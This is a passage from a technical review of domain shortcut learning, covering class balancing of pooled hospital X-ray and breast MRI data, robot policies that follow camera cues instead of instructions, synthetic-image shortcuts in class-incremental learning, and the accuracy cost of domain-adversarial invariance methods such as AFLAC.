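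Discarding too much data to balance the classes can push a network towards the shortcut. *Imbalanced Classification through the Lens of Spurious Correlations* (2025) reports an experiment on Camelyon17, a set of lymph-node images from several hospitals. The training data had only 100 positive examples, and one hospital trait appeared in 90% of the positives and 10% of the negatives. Average accuracy over the four combinations of class and trait was lowest with the fewest negatives, because the network learned weak features and relied partly on the hospital. Accuracy rose with a moderate surplus of negatives and fell again when the surplus became severe.

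Reweighting keeps all the data, but it can have little effect in large networks. A network with enough parameters can memorise its few rare examples. Their training loss then falls almost to zero, so multiplying it by five makes little difference. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026), a paper on a software library for data whose sources differ in class rates, summarises earlier work in which undersampling protected the minority group in very large models and extra weight did not. In a toy problem in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (2021), both methods led the model to the real feature, but with reweighting the result got worse as training continued, so the researcher had to stop at the right moment. Compton and colleagues tested only undersampling, and note that reweighting might have given different results.

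### What balancing achieved

In 45 of the 47 cases where pooling had reduced worst-group accuracy, the balanced two-hospital network did better on that measure than the unbalanced one. But it beat the single-hospital network in only 33 of the 47, and in the other 14 the best choice was still to leave the second hospital out.

Balancing was much riskier where pooling had already helped, lowering worst-group accuracy in 26 of those 61 cases. Much of the harm seems to come from the images lost in balancing. When Compton and colleagues gave the balanced and unbalanced networks equal amounts of data, balancing did harm in 16% of all comparisons, down from about a quarter.

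Balancing helped most when the two hospitals' disease rates were far apart, regardless of which hospital had the higher rate. A regression on the size of that gap, again with terms for each disease, predicted changes that correlated at 0.74 with the actual ones. So even though a wide gap means discarding more images, removing a strong shortcut usually helped more than losing those images hurt.

The results by hospital suggest that the benefit of balancing depends on which hospital's images it discards. Balancing reduced the share of cases in which adding NIH did harm from 59% to 22%, but for CheXpert the share fell only from 37% to 30%. This may be because CheXpert has the highest rates of four of the seven conditions, so balancing after adding it often meant discarding healthy images from the original hospital.

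Simulations show that balancing can reduce a network's reliance on a simple shortcut when data are plentiful. Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, trained networks to separate low handwritten digits from high ones. They replaced the top of each image with red or blue noise, so that colour nearly determined the class. On test images where colour and class were unrelated, worst-group accuracy was 38% after ordinary training and 84% after balanced training. Colour could be recovered almost perfectly from the features of the ordinarily trained network, but only at chance level from those of the balanced network.

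Schrouff and colleagues had less success with product reviews, where the task was to predict from the text whether readers would find a review helpful. They added an artificial marker to the text that was associated with the label. A network trained on equal numbers of each class, but with the marker's association intact, had a worst-group accuracy of 9% on neutral data. Balancing the data to remove the association raised this to 40%, but overall accuracy on neutral data was only 58%, barely higher than the first network's. They argue that balancing can't be relied on to give the best possible model when the input influences the label, as a review's text influences its readers. In most medical images, the label influences the input instead, because the disease affects how the image looks.

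### Independent overall, dependent given the image

Balancing can fail even with unlimited data, as Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2021) argue in *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations*. Balancing makes the class independent of the domain across the whole training set. But a network predicts from the image, and the class and domain can still be dependent among images that share a feature.

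Suppose the two clinics now contribute equal numbers of ill and healthy patients. A bright patch appears in an image if the patient is ill, if the image comes from clinic B, or both. An image without the patch must show a healthy patient at clinic A. The images with the patch fall into three equal groups: ill patients at A, ill patients at B and healthy patients at B, so two thirds of them show ill patients.

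A network given only the patch would do best by labelling every patient with a patch as ill. This rule is right for 75% of patients, the same share as the real clue, but it is wrong for every healthy patient at clinic B. Clinic and disease are independent overall but not among patients with a patch, because all such patients at clinic A are ill, compared with half of those at clinic B. If clinic B later supplied most of the healthy patients, the rule would misdiagnose most healthy people.

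A network that could also tell which clinic an image came from would avoid this mistake, since it could trust the patch at clinic A and ignore it at clinic B. In general, the problem disappears when the domain says nothing more about the class once the image is known:

P(Y | X, E) = P(Y | X)

This condition holds automatically in balanced data if the image completely reveals the domain. Puli and colleagues prove that when it holds, the ideal model of the balanced data predicts at least as well as the overall class rates alone, no matter how the link between domain and class changes. Oddly, this makes balancing safest when the source is easiest to recognise. But the guarantee covers only new mixtures of the same domains, and images from a new hospital can contain traces that the network has never seen.

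Compton and colleagues use this argument to explain some of their failures. Balancing failed most often for atelectasis, and the hospital was hardest to identify from the features of the atelectasis networks, at 93% compared with 99% for the others. This fits the theory, but the difference is small and involves only one condition, and lost images could also explain the failures.

Puli and colleagues give a numerical example in which an input has two parts, x₁ = y − z + noise and x₂ = y + z + noise, where y is the class and z is a nuisance such as the domain. Both parts mix y with z, so even after balancing, a model can improve its predictions by using them in ways that depend on how z behaves. The sum of the two parts, 2y + noise, is safe because z cancels. Puli and colleagues' method therefore balances the data first, then penalises any representation that, together with the class, carries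 information about z. In a simulation where the relation between y and z reversed at test time, ordinary training reached 39% accuracy, their method 58% and the sum 62%.

They also tried the method on real X-rays. In training, 90% of the pneumonia images came from MIMIC and 90% of the healthy ones from CheXpert, and in the test set these proportions were reversed. The method used the border of each image, outside the lungs, as a stand-in for everything that marks the source. Ordinary training scored 89% on held-out images with the same proportions as the training data, but 37% on the test set, well below the 50% expected by chance. Their method, with reweighting, scored 61% on the test set. They compared it with ordinary training but not with balancing alone, so we can't tell how much of the 24-point gain came from the penalty.

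Schrouff and colleagues built the mixed feature into their digits. The noise now took one colour only when the digit was low and a hidden factor was off, and the other colour in all remaining cases, much like the bright patch. After balancing on the class and the hidden factor, the network was 90% accurate on data like its training data. On images whose colour depended on the hidden factor alone, worst-group accuracy was 0%. In training, the first colour had appeared only with low digits, and the network evidently learned to predict a low digit from that colour alone. This test is harsher than Puli and colleagues' theory considers, because it changes how the images are generated and not only which classes come from which domain.

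Balancing also removes a dependence only if someone has recorded the factor involved. In another version, Schrouff and colleagues added a small cross whose position was related to both the class and the colour, and balanced on the colour alone. Worst-group accuracy was 56% on data where neither position nor colour predicted the class. Balancing by hospital can miss factors in the same way. Puli and colleagues point out that departments within a hospital may use different scanners, so disease rates can be equal across hospitals but very unequal across scanners.

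### Mixing sources in breast MRI

If every example of a class comes from one source, researchers have to find new examples before they can balance anything. Dadrast and Usefi (2026), in *Cross-Dataset Generalization in Breast MRI Tumor Classification via Class-Wise Dataset Mixing*, tried this with networks that decide whether a slice of a breast scan contains a tumour. They first took all the tumour slices from a collection at Duke University and all the healthy ones from another collection, fastMRI, so that the source gave away the answer every time. Then they added fastMRI tumour slices and healthy Duke slices, an approach they call class-wise mixing. They tested two networks on a third collection, MAMA-MIA:

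| Training data | Network | Accuracy | Accuracy on tumour slices | Accuracy on healthy slices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One source per class | WaveViT-Small | 50.5% | 99.9% | 1% |
| One source per class | EfficientNet-B3 | 52.7% | 99.5% | 6% |
| Both sources in each class | WaveViT-Small | 84.6% | 96.5% | 73% |
| Both sources in each class | EfficientNet-B3 | 88.8% | 99.7% | 78% |

The last column follows from the reported precision and recall. With one source per class, both networks classified almost every slice as containing a tumour. Mixing sources barely changed the results on tumour slices, and nearly all the improvement came from healthy ones.

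The mixed data were still far from balanced. For each class, Dadrast and Usefi aimed to add 40% as many slices as the main source supplied, but fastMRI had too few tumour slices to reach that target. About 89% of the Duke training slices contained a tumour, compared with 38% of the fastMRI ones. Measured by mutual information, knowing the source still removed about 23% of the uncertainty about the class, down from 100% before mixing. Guessing the class from the source was right for 80% of the training slices, where before it had been right for all of them. If the shortcut caused the original failure, a modest number of counterexamples was enough to get the model to learn from the tumour itself.

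But mixing also added roughly 6,000 slices to a training set of about 25,000, so some of the gain may come from the extra data rather than from the changed link between source and class. Dadrast and Usefi didn't train a network on an equally large set that kept one source per class.

Adding the healthy Duke slices also changed the type of healthy slice in the training data. The original healthy slices all came from women without cancer, whereas Duke's came from cancer patients, at a distance from the tumour. The healthy slices in the test set also come from cancer patients. The original training labels therefore separated women with cancer from women without it, whereas the test labels separate slices that contain the tumour from slices that don't. A network that had learned some real sign of cancer visible throughout the breast would also have labelled nearly every test slice as a tumour.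 One could separate this explanation from the shortcut by adding healthy slices from cancer patients at a third site instead of Duke's.

The test may also not have been independent. Dadrast and Usefi describe MAMA-MIA's 1,506 cases as coming from I-SPY2, a multi-centre trial. In *A large-scale multicenter breast cancer DCE-MRI benchmark dataset with expert segmentations*, Garrucho, Kushibar and colleagues (2024), who built the collection, count only 980 cases from that trial and 291 from Duke. Dadrast and Usefi kept only scans that show both breasts, and 291 of the 465 such scans in MAMA-MIA are from Duke. They may have used the I-SPY2 cases alone, as one of their headings suggests. If they didn't, more than half of the test patients could have come from Duke, a training source, and some could have been in the training set. The mixed networks' scores would then be much weaker evidence of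 how well they work at new hospitals.

### What balancing needs

Neither reweighting nor undersampling could have fixed the original breast MRI data. The smallest group had no slices, so undersampling every group to that size would have left no data. Reweighting also fails when a class never occurs in a domain, because P(Y|E) is zero and there are no examples to weight.

Researchers can balance pooled data only if each class appears in more than one domain and different classes appear in the same domain. If two hospitals supplied only ill patients and two others only healthy ones, each class would have two sources, but the hospital would still predict the disease perfectly. Domain and class can be fully independent only if every class appears in every domain.

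The shared groups must also be large enough to learn from. If half of all pooled patients were ill but only 3 of clinic B's 1,000 patients were, reweighting would give each of those three patients' images a weight of about 167, and a large network could memorise them.

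## Does the same failure occur in robots and in training on generated data?

Domain shortcuts can also arise in robots and in training on generated data. A robot may choose its movement by recognising the camera angle instead of following its instruction. A network that learns classes in stages, with generated images replacing photographs of the earlier classes, may classify every real photograph as one of the new classes. In both cases the domain often completely determines the correct movement or class, whereas the hospitals in the X-ray studies all had both ill and healthy patients.

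### Fragmented robot collections

General-purpose robot policies are networks that turn camera images, and usually a written instruction, into movements. Developers train them on demonstrations pooled from many laboratories. The largest open collection, Open X-Embodiment, has over a million recordings. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) used a simulator to test three policies trained on this collection. They told each policy to put a spoon on a towel, a task from the Bridge sub-dataset. All three consistently picked up a Coke can instead, a task found only in the RT-1 sub-dataset.

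Xing and colleagues then measured how varied 27 of the sub-datasets were. They took the first image of each recording, computed its features with two pretrained networks, and scaled each feature vector to length 1. The diversity of a sub-dataset is

1 / E[exp(−t‖u − v‖²)]

where u and v are the feature vectors of two randomly chosen recordings and t controls how close two images must be to count as similar. If every recording starts with the same view, the score is 1, and it rises as the views spread out. A matching score for disparity draws u and v from different sub-datasets. Low diversity combined with high disparity means the collection is fragmented into small, isolated clusters.

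Every sub-dataset was far less diverse than common collections of photographs and captions. Most contained fewer than ten tasks. Of the 182,158 tasks, only 165 appeared in more than one sub-dataset, and only 13 of the 351 pairs of sub-datasets shared any task.

To explain why this matters, Xing and colleagues consider two equally large sub-datasets with no tasks or viewpoints in common. Within each, the task u is independent of the viewpoint v. They show that the normalised mutual information is

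2I(u;v) / (H(u) + H(v)) = 4 / (C + 4)

where C adds up the entropies of task and viewpoint within each sub-dataset. With one task and one viewpoint in each, C is 0 and the score is 1. With two equally common tasks and two equally common viewpoints in each, C is 4 and the score is 0.5. They conclude that diversity weakens the shortcut. But I(u;v) is 1 bit in both cases, because the viewpoint still reveals the sub-dataset with certainty. Only the denominator has grown.

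They also derive an upper bound that falls to zero when the sub-datasets overlap completely, but the proof works only if the shared tasks and viewpoints are equally common in both. Suppose both sub-datasets contain the same two tasks and the same two viewpoints, but the first task and the first viewpoint each make up 90% of one sub-dataset and 10% of the other. The bound is then 0, while the true score is 0.32. Overlap is therefore not enough if the proportions differ, as with the two clinics.

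The experiments support diversity more strongly than the formula does. In LIBERO, a benchmark with a simulated robot arm, Xing and colleagues paired one range of camera angles with one set of bowl positions, and another range with another set. They tested three policies on the swapped pairs. Widening each range of angles, or moving the two ranges closer together, reduced the shortcut and took all three policies from no successes to some. More bowl positions helped the two policies that received instructions, but not the one that saw only images. Diversity was harmful when it was tied to the task. Going from two viewpoints to ten, with a separate viewpoint for each task, cut one policy's success to zero.

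They also fine-tuned π0, a policy pretrained on large robot datasets, to control a real arm. One camera filmed 20 demonstrations of moving a tissue bag, and another filmed 20 of moving a snack bag. Both bags were always on the table. In the test, the robot received each instruction with the other camera's view. People watched the videos and scored each trial 1 for a clear shortcut, 0.5 for an ambiguous one and 0 for none.

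| Training data | Average shortcut score | Success with cameras swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Original demonstrations | 0.6 | 20% |
| With a third object, filmed by both cameras | 0 | 75% |
| With generated views from the other camera | 0.15 | 55% |

Adding the third object is the more surprising remedy, because none of the added demonstrations paired either bag's instruction with the other camera. They did show that the same camera view could go with different instructions. In another experiment, software swapped a banana and a watermelon between scenes by cutting out one and pasting in the other. This lowered the shortcut score from 0.8 to 0.25 on the real arm, and a similar swap in a simulator lowered it from 1.0 to 0.68. These tests used ten trials per condition and small sets of demonstrations. Xing and colleagues say they haven't tried augmentation on the full Open X-Embodiment collection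 or identified which cues its policies rely on.

### When a visual cue replaces the instruction

Vision-language-action models are robot policies built on networks that have already learned from images and text, so developers expect them to understand instructions. But if each training scene comes with only one task, the instruction is redundant. Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, express this as

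I(ℓ; a | v) ≤ H(ℓ | v)

where ℓ is the instruction, a the action and v the camera view. If the view determines the instruction, the right-hand side is zero, and the instruction adds no information about the action. They trained a policy without any instructions, and it succeeded in 90.2%, 99.6% and 86.0% of trials on three LIBERO test suites. With instructions, the figures were 97.8%, 98.8% and 92.0%. Only on the fourth suite, where the same scene has several possible tasks, did the policy without instructions fail, at 9.8% compared with 97.4%.

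High scores on the first three suites are therefore weak evidence that a policy follows instructions. In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave released models new but feasible instructions in familiar scenes. One of the strongest models, π0.5, completed the requested task in 13.2% of trials and the scene's original task in 60.9%.

*When Listening Becomes Easier* (Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues, 2026) uses a cleaner test with two tasks and two visual cues. In training, task A always appears with cue A and task B with cue B. The crossed test swaps the cues. The *shortcut rate* is the percentage of crossed trials in which the robot attempts the task that matches the cue. A robot that attempts the right task but drops the bowl fails the trial without raising the shortcut rate.

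Their remedy, *task scrubbing*, adds a small classifier that tries to predict the task from the visual features. The training signal changes sign as it passes from this classifier back into the visual part of the network, so the visual part learns to make the classifier fail. Meanwhile, the policy continues to learn from the demonstrations. With two very different camera viewpoints as the cues, the results before and after scrubbing, averaged over three training runs, were:

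| Model | Shortcut rate | Success on crossed pairs | Success on training pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 99% → 0% | 0% → 48% | 70% → 69% |
| π0.5 | 100% → 28% | 0% → 28% | 66% → 45% |
| MiniVLA | 100% → 0% | 0% → 26% | 50% → 44% |
| SmolVLA | 0% → 0% | 10% → 73% | 62% → 74% |

One π0.5 run still had a shortcut rate of about 90%, which the average doesn't show. SmolVLA never took the shortcut but still failed most crossed trials, so scrubbing must also help in some other way. A variant of SmolVLA was tested on a real two-armed robot, where a cup's colour and a towel in the background both indicated the task. It went from following the cue every time to succeeding in every crossed trial.

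Scrubbing did not erase the cue, since linear probes trained afterwards could still identify the task from the visual features. Gerigk and colleagues suggest that scrubbing keeps changing how the features represent the cue, which makes the instruction a steadier guide during training. They chose the strength of scrubbing for each model partly by its results on crossed pairs. A developer with only the original pairs couldn't do that, and the researchers say there is still no method for choosing the strength without crossed data. They also tested only two tasks at a time.

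Some robots fail because of the instruction itself. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) moved the requested object and found that π0.5 usually reached for where that object had been in training. When they blocked the direct route from the instruction to the action, the robot reached the moved object in 64 of 200 trials, up from 29. Giving the instruction more influence, as scrubbing does, might not fix this problem.

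### Synthetic old classes, real new classes

In *class-incremental learning*, a network learns classes in stages and must still recognise the earlier ones. Developers who cannot keep the old photographs because of privacy or storage limits can train on generated images of the old classes instead. *Breaking the Synthetic-Real Domain Shortcut* (2026) tries this on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, which the network learns ten at a time. A fixed text-to-image model generates images of the old classes from captions of the original photographs. The new classes and the test use real photographs.

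Every real training image belongs to a new class, so during training the network can separate new classes from old ones by whether an image looks real. Accuracy averaged 33.3% over the ten stages, but it was above 80% when the network had to choose only among the ten classes from the correct stage. The network could still tell the old classes apart, but it assigned most real photographs of them to the newest stage's classes.

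The paper explains this with a simple model of the features. It considers one old class and one new class, with v_s as the direction that separates their subjects and v_d as the direction that separates real images from synthetic ones. Leaving out noise, new training images have the features v_s + v_d, and old ones have −v_s − v_d. Each training step then moves the weights of a linear classifier along v_s + v_d. A real photograph of the old class has the features v_d − v_s, so if the two directions are at right angles, its score is proportional to

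(v_s + v_d) · (v_d − v_s) = ‖v_d‖² − ‖v_s‖²

A positive score means "new", so the classifier gets the old class wrong whenever the difference between real and synthetic images is larger than the difference between the subjects.

The remedy, called DREAM, estimates the domain directions and shrinks them. It first generates synthetic images of the new classes too, which provides real and synthetic examples of the same subjects. For each new class, it subtracts the average synthetic features from those of each real image and finds the main direction of the differences. It combines these into five shared directions, the columns of a matrix U, and replaces each feature vector z with

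(I − 0.8UUᵀ)(z − μ)

where μ is the average for real or synthetic images, whichever applies. This removes 80% of the features' component along the domain directions. A further loss term pulls synthetic images towards the average real image of their class.

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No remedy | 33.3% |
| Subtracting the averages only | 41.0% |
| Shrinking the domain directions only | 58.5% |
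| Both | 67.7% |
| Both, with the extra loss term | 69.7% |
| The same, but removing the directions completely | 56.9% |

The method can help old classes only if their real and synthetic data differ in the same way as those of new classes. When the researchers tested this by applying directions estimated from new classes to old ones, the average distance between the old classes' real and synthetic centres fell from 1.14 to 0.56. This suggests the directions are largely shared, though about half the gap remained.

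Another of their experiments is less convincing. Adding real photographs of old classes raised accuracy from 69.7% to as much as 80.0%, and they attribute the gain to the shortcut disappearing. But these runs already seem to have included DREAM, since the starting accuracy is the same, so the gain may simply come from better training images.

Better generators are unlikely to solve the problem soon. *Always Be Dreaming* (Smith, Hsu and colleagues, 2021) described the same failure with an earlier kind of synthetic image. Without DREAM, switching from Stable Diffusion 1.5 to the newer Qwen-Image raised accuracy only from 32.7% to 33.3%. *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* (2026) also reports that a classifier could very reliably separate real from generated images of the same ImageNet class, even with modern generators.

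### Comparing the cases

| Case | Domain | Class | Association in training | Remedy | What it changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled robot data | Sub-dataset, visible in the viewpoint or background | Task and its movements | Nearly complete | Demonstrations or edited images that link the sub-datasets | Data |
| Cue instead of instruction | Viewpoint, background or object colour | Requested task | Complete | Task scrubbing | Model |
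| Generated old classes | Real or synthetic | New or old | Every real image is new | Shrinking the domain directions | Mainly the model, with some added synthetic images |

When the association is complete, the shortcut and the intended rule fit the training data equally well, so training accuracy doesn't determine which one the model learns. Xing and colleagues' analysis of a linear model suggests that the model relies on the feature with the larger spread, because the initial training signal for a feature grows in proportion to the distance between the sub-datasets in that feature. In Open X-Embodiment, the sub-datasets' images differ much more than their instructions do, which would favour the visual cue. The same argument applies to real and synthetic images.

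The shortcut rate depends on the network as well as the data. On the same demonstrations, Gerigk and colleagues measured shortcut rates of 0% for SmolVLA and 45% for a version built on an older vision-language network.

As with the original breast MRI data, reweighting can't fix a complete association. The data remedies add new combinations, while the model remedies use information from another source. Scrubbing can hide the task in the image because the model still gets it from the instruction, and DREAM can isolate the domain directions because it uses real and synthetic images of the same new classes. If one hospital supplied only ill patients and another only healthy ones, their X-rays would include neither a separate instruction nor images of the same class from both hospitals.

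## Why does removing all domain information cost accuracy, and when should some be kept?

Many methods for domain generalisation try to remove all information about the domain, such as which hospital an image came from, so that the network can't use it as a shortcut. But when hospitals have different disease rates, whether a patient has the disease is itself evidence about the hospital. Removing all information about the hospital therefore also removes much of the information about the disease.

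### How domain-adversarial training works

Domain-adversarial training is the best-known method of this kind, and the task scrubbing that researchers tried on robots works in much the same way. Akuzawa, Iwasawa and Matsuo (2019), in *Adversarial Invariant Feature Learning with Accuracy Constraint for Domain Generalization*, describe its three parts: the feature function F, or *encoder*; the classifier G; and a *discriminator* D, which predicts the domain from the representation F(X). Training repeats these steps:

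1. The encoder computes representations for a batch of examples from several domains.
2. The discriminator's weights change so that it predicts the domains better.
3. The classifier's weights change so that it predicts the classes better.
4. The encoder's weights change so that the classifier's loss falls and the discriminator's loss rises.

As a formula, training looks for

min over F and G, max over D, of the average of L_Y − γL_E

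where L_Y = −log G(Y | F(X)) is the classifier's loss, L_E = −log D(E | F(X)) is the discriminator's loss, and γ sets how much weight the discriminator gets.

To find out what this objective rewards, hold the encoder fixed and let the other two parts train as well as they can. (From here on, F is short for F(X).) The discriminator then outputs the true probabilities P(E|F), and its average loss is the conditional entropy H(E|F), the uncertainty about the domain that remains once the representation is known. The classifier's average loss is H(Y|F) for the same reason. The encoder is therefore minimising

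H(Y|F) − γH(E|F)

The first term rewards information about the class. The second rewards uncertainty about the domain, which can't exceed H(E), the uncertainty without access to the representation. It reaches that maximum only if the representation is independent of the domain, so that F(X) has the same distribution in every domain. Matching these distributions without conditioning on the class is called *marginal matching*. The hope is that a classifier trained on features whose distribution is similar across the training domains will also work on a new one.

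Real discriminators have limited power, so the match is only approximate, as it was after task scrubbing.

### A 40% error rate at the two clinics

In the two-clinic example, 90% of patients are ill at clinic A and 10% at clinic B. If the images showed the disease perfectly, a model could classify every patient correctly, but not from a representation that is independent of the clinic. Any prediction made from such a representation is also independent of the clinic, so the model must label the same share r of patients as ill at both clinics. Its error rate is then at least |0.9 − r| at clinic A and at least |r − 0.1| at clinic B. These add up to at least 0.8 for any r, so the average error rate across the two clinics is at least 40%.

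A model can reach this limit. With r = 0.5, it would miss four ninths of the ill patients at clinic A and wrongly diagnose four ninths of the healthy patients at clinic B. The encoder would have to identify the clinic to do this, because it must make opposite errors at the two clinics.

Zhao and Gordon (2019) prove in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* that if a yes-or-no prediction is independent of which group a person belongs to, the error rates in two groups add up to at least the difference between their rates of positive cases. At least one group must therefore have an error rate of at least half that difference. They study fairness between groups of people, but the same mathematics applies to training domains.

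The limit matters even when diseases are rare. In the X-ray collections described earlier, 6.8% of the MIMIC images and 1.3% of the NIH images showed pneumonia. If a model's predictions were independent of the hospital and correct on every NIH image, it would predict pneumonia in only 1.3% of the MIMIC images and miss at least 81% of the cases there.

Although these errors are on the training domains, where the shortcut also works, they matter for new hospitals too, because the encoder becomes independent of the clinic by discarding evidence of disease that would have been useful anywhere. For example, the original, imperfect clue is equally reliable at both clinics, but it points to illness in 70% of patients at clinic A and 30% at clinic B, only because more patients are ill at A. Marginal matching penalises the encoder for keeping this clue.

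Partial matching reduces the conflict. Zhao and Gordon show that if the two groups' shares of positive predictions differ by some amount, the lower limit on the summed errors falls by that amount. They also tested an adversary on US census data, where the task was to predict whether a person had a high income and the adversary predicted the person's sex. In the data, 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women had high incomes.

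| Weight on the discriminator | Overall error | Sum of the two groups' errors | Difference in positive predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.7% | 27.5% | 18.9 points |
| 1 | 16.2% | 28.6% | 11.3 points |
| 5 | 16.6% | 29.5% | 3.2 points |
| 50 | 20.1% | 36.0% | 2.8 points |

The theorem explains only part of the rise in error. Raising the weight from 5 to 50 added 3.5 points of overall error but made the predictions hardly any more equal. With a difference of 2.8 points, the theorem's lower bound on the summed errors is 16.9%, far below the 36.0% in the last row. Strong adversarial training evidently removed more information than was needed to equalize the predictions.

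A similar limit applies to domain adaptation, where developers have unlabelled data from the new domain during training. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019) proves that when class rates differ between the old and new domains, no invariant representation can bring the joint error on both below a certain minimum. Matching the features more closely raises this minimum, although a poorly matched model can still have a higher error. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) states the result more strongly, concluding that better matching makes the joint error worse.

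Adding a second kind of matching makes things worse still. Matsui Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, consider features that satisfy both marginal matching and conditional matching, which requires the same distribution in every domain separately for each class. They prove that such features carry no information about a yes-or-no class if its rate differs between the domains. For the two clinics the proof takes one line. If conditional matching holds, then

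P(F|A) − P(F|B) = (0.9 − 0.1) × [P(F|ill) − P(F|healthy)]

Marginal matching makes the left side zero, so the features must have the same distribution in ill and healthy patients.

They also give the exact exchange rate for imperfect matching. In any domain, the difference between the features' distributions in the two classes is at most

(ε + ρ) / |p_A − p_B|

where ε is the mismatch between domains overall, ρ is the larger of the two mismatches within a class, and p_A and p_B are the class rates. The real clue lies exactly on this limit. It points to illness in 75% of ill patients and 25% of healthy ones, a difference of 0.5. It has no mismatch within either class, and its overall mismatch is 0.4, which divided by 0.8 gives 0.5. When Matsui Smola and Smola trained adversarial encoders and two other kinds on income and reoffending data, most of the results fell well short of the limit.

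### How much invariance costs nothing?

Akuzawa and colleagues ask when a representation can be both perfectly invariant and as accurate as possible. Their argument starts from two facts about entropy. Uncertainty about the domain can't exceed uncertainty about the domain and class together, and once the class is known, also learning F can't increase the uncertainty about the domain. Therefore

H(E|F) ≤ H(E,Y|F) = H(Y|F) + H(E|F,Y) ≤ H(Y|F) + H(E|Y)

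Now suppose that one representation achieves both aims. Perfect invariance means H(E|F) = H(E). The best possible accuracy, measured by the loss, means H(Y|F) = H(Y|X), so that the representation predicts the class as well as the whole input does. Substituting both into the inequality gives

H(E) − H(E|Y) ≤ H(Y|X)

The left side is the domain-class dependence I(E;Y). The two aims are therefore incompatible whenever I(E;Y) is greater than H(Y|X), the uncertainty about the class that remains once the input is known. If the input determines the class completely, H(Y|X) is zero and any dependence makes the aims incompatible.

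The same inequality gives the most invariance a representation can have without losing accuracy. With noise-free labels, the most accurate representation has H(Y|F) = 0, so H(E|F) is at most H(E|Y). This means the representation must reveal at least as much about the domain as the class does, and one that contains only the class reveals exactly that much. At the two clinics with perfect images, knowing whether a patient is ill reduces the uncertainty about the clinic from 1 bit to 0.469 bits, so 0.469 bits is the most uncertainty a representation can leave without losing accuracy.

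Noisy labels change this conclusion more than the theorem suggests. With the original clue, H(Y|X) is about 0.40 bits, still less than the dependence of 0.53 bits, so perfect invariance remains incompatible with the best accuracy. "Best accuracy" here means the lowest loss on the pooled training data, where knowing the clinic helps. The four combinations of clinic and clue give four different probabilities of illness. A representation with the lowest possible loss must distinguish all four, so it reveals the clinic exactly. Any degree of invariance therefore raises the training loss in this case, and a developer who insisted on keeping all of the training accuracy would also keep the shortcut.

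### AFLAC

Akuzawa and colleagues turned the noise-free result into a training method called AFLAC, for adversarial feature learning with accuracy constraint. The discriminator learns to predict the domain as before. Instead of maximising the discriminator's loss, the encoder minimises

L_Y + γ KL[P(E|Y) ‖ D(E|F)]

where the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, measures how far the discriminator's output is from a target distribution. The target is the share of each domain among training examples of the same class, which a developer can get by counting. For an ill patient at the two clinics it is 90% for A and 10% for B, whichever clinic the patient attended. If the output matches the target for every example, then H(E|F) = H(E|Y).

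Encoding the clinic is still penalized, even though the target depends heavily on the class. If the representation reveals the clinic, the discriminator assigns clinic B a probability near 1 for an ill patient there, while the target is 10%, so the penalty is very large. The table gives the average penalty in bits for several representations, assuming an ideal discriminator. The middle column replaces the AFLAC target with each clinic's overall share, 50%, which amounts to marginal matching.

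| What the representation contains | Penalty with overall shares | Penalty with AFLAC |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0.53 |
| The true class | 0.74 | 0 |
| The real clue, right 75% of the time | 0.13 | 0.41 |
| A signal of the clinic, right 90% of the time | 0.74 | 0.46 |
| A signal of the clinic, right 99% of the time | 2.33 | 0.78 |

With overall shares, an empty representation gets the lowest penalty. With AFLAC, a representation of the true class gets the lowest penalty, and encoding the real clue gets a lower penalty than encoding nothing. But a blurred signal of the clinic also gets a slightly lower penalty than an empty representation, because the clinic is itself evidence of the class. AFLAC therefore discourages sharp encoding of the clinic but doesn't rule out a weaker form of the shortcut.

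Akuzawa and colleagues tested AFLAC on four kinds of data, always on domains that training had left out. The first was a set of handwritten digits rotated by different angles, with some digits rarer at some angles. PACS contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of seven kinds of object. WISDM contains movement recordings from 36 wearers of a sensor, and IEMOCAP contains emotional speech from ten actors. The average accuracies were:

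| Data | Plain network | Domain-adversarial training | AFLAC with overall shares | AFLAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated digits | 92.3% | 92.6% | 93.3% | 94.2% |
| PACS | 67.4% | 67.2% | 67.2% | 68.0% |
| WISDM | 84.0% | 83.8% | 83.7% | 84.4% |
| IEMOCAP | 62.4% | 60.3% | 63.3% | 64.0% |

AFLAC had the highest average each time, but on the real data it beat the plain network by only 0.4 to 1.6 points. On PACS it gained 1.3 points on photographs and 2.3 on paintings, made no difference on cartoons and lost 1.3 points on sketches. The loss on sketches fits the theory, since the training data had the weakest domain-class dependence when sketches were the test domain, but the dependence was strongest for cartoons, where there was no gain. Domain-adversarial training had a poor average on IEMOCAP because of one actor, on whom its accuracy was 47.2%, compared with 76.6% for the plain network.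 On average, it did slightly better than the plain network on the other nine actors.

The experiments also suggest that tuning is part of the practical problem. With a well-chosen γ, domain-adversarial training sometimes beat AFLAC. But a developer has to choose γ without data from the new domain, and a poor choice hurt domain-adversarial training much more than it hurt AFLAC.

### When does knowing the domain help?

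Akuzawa and colleagues argue for keeping some domain information because a new domain may resemble an old one. For example, if a new person wearing a motion sensor moves like a young person, they are more likely to be jogging. But resemblance alone doesn't determine whether keeping the information helps.

Suppose a third clinic uses the same scanner as clinic A. A model that combines the clinic with the real clue will label everyone there ill, so its accuracy equals the share of patients who are ill. The clue alone is right 75% of the time, so recognising the scanner helps only if more than 75% of the new clinic's patients are ill, and the look of the images doesn't show whether that is true. Even if 80% are ill and average accuracy rises, the model misdiagnoses every healthy patient.

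Domain information can be worth keeping if the new domain relates to the class in a similar way to a training domain, or if the developer can estimate the new domain's effect another way. Four papers from 2026 rely on different versions of this condition.

### Modelling the domain's effect

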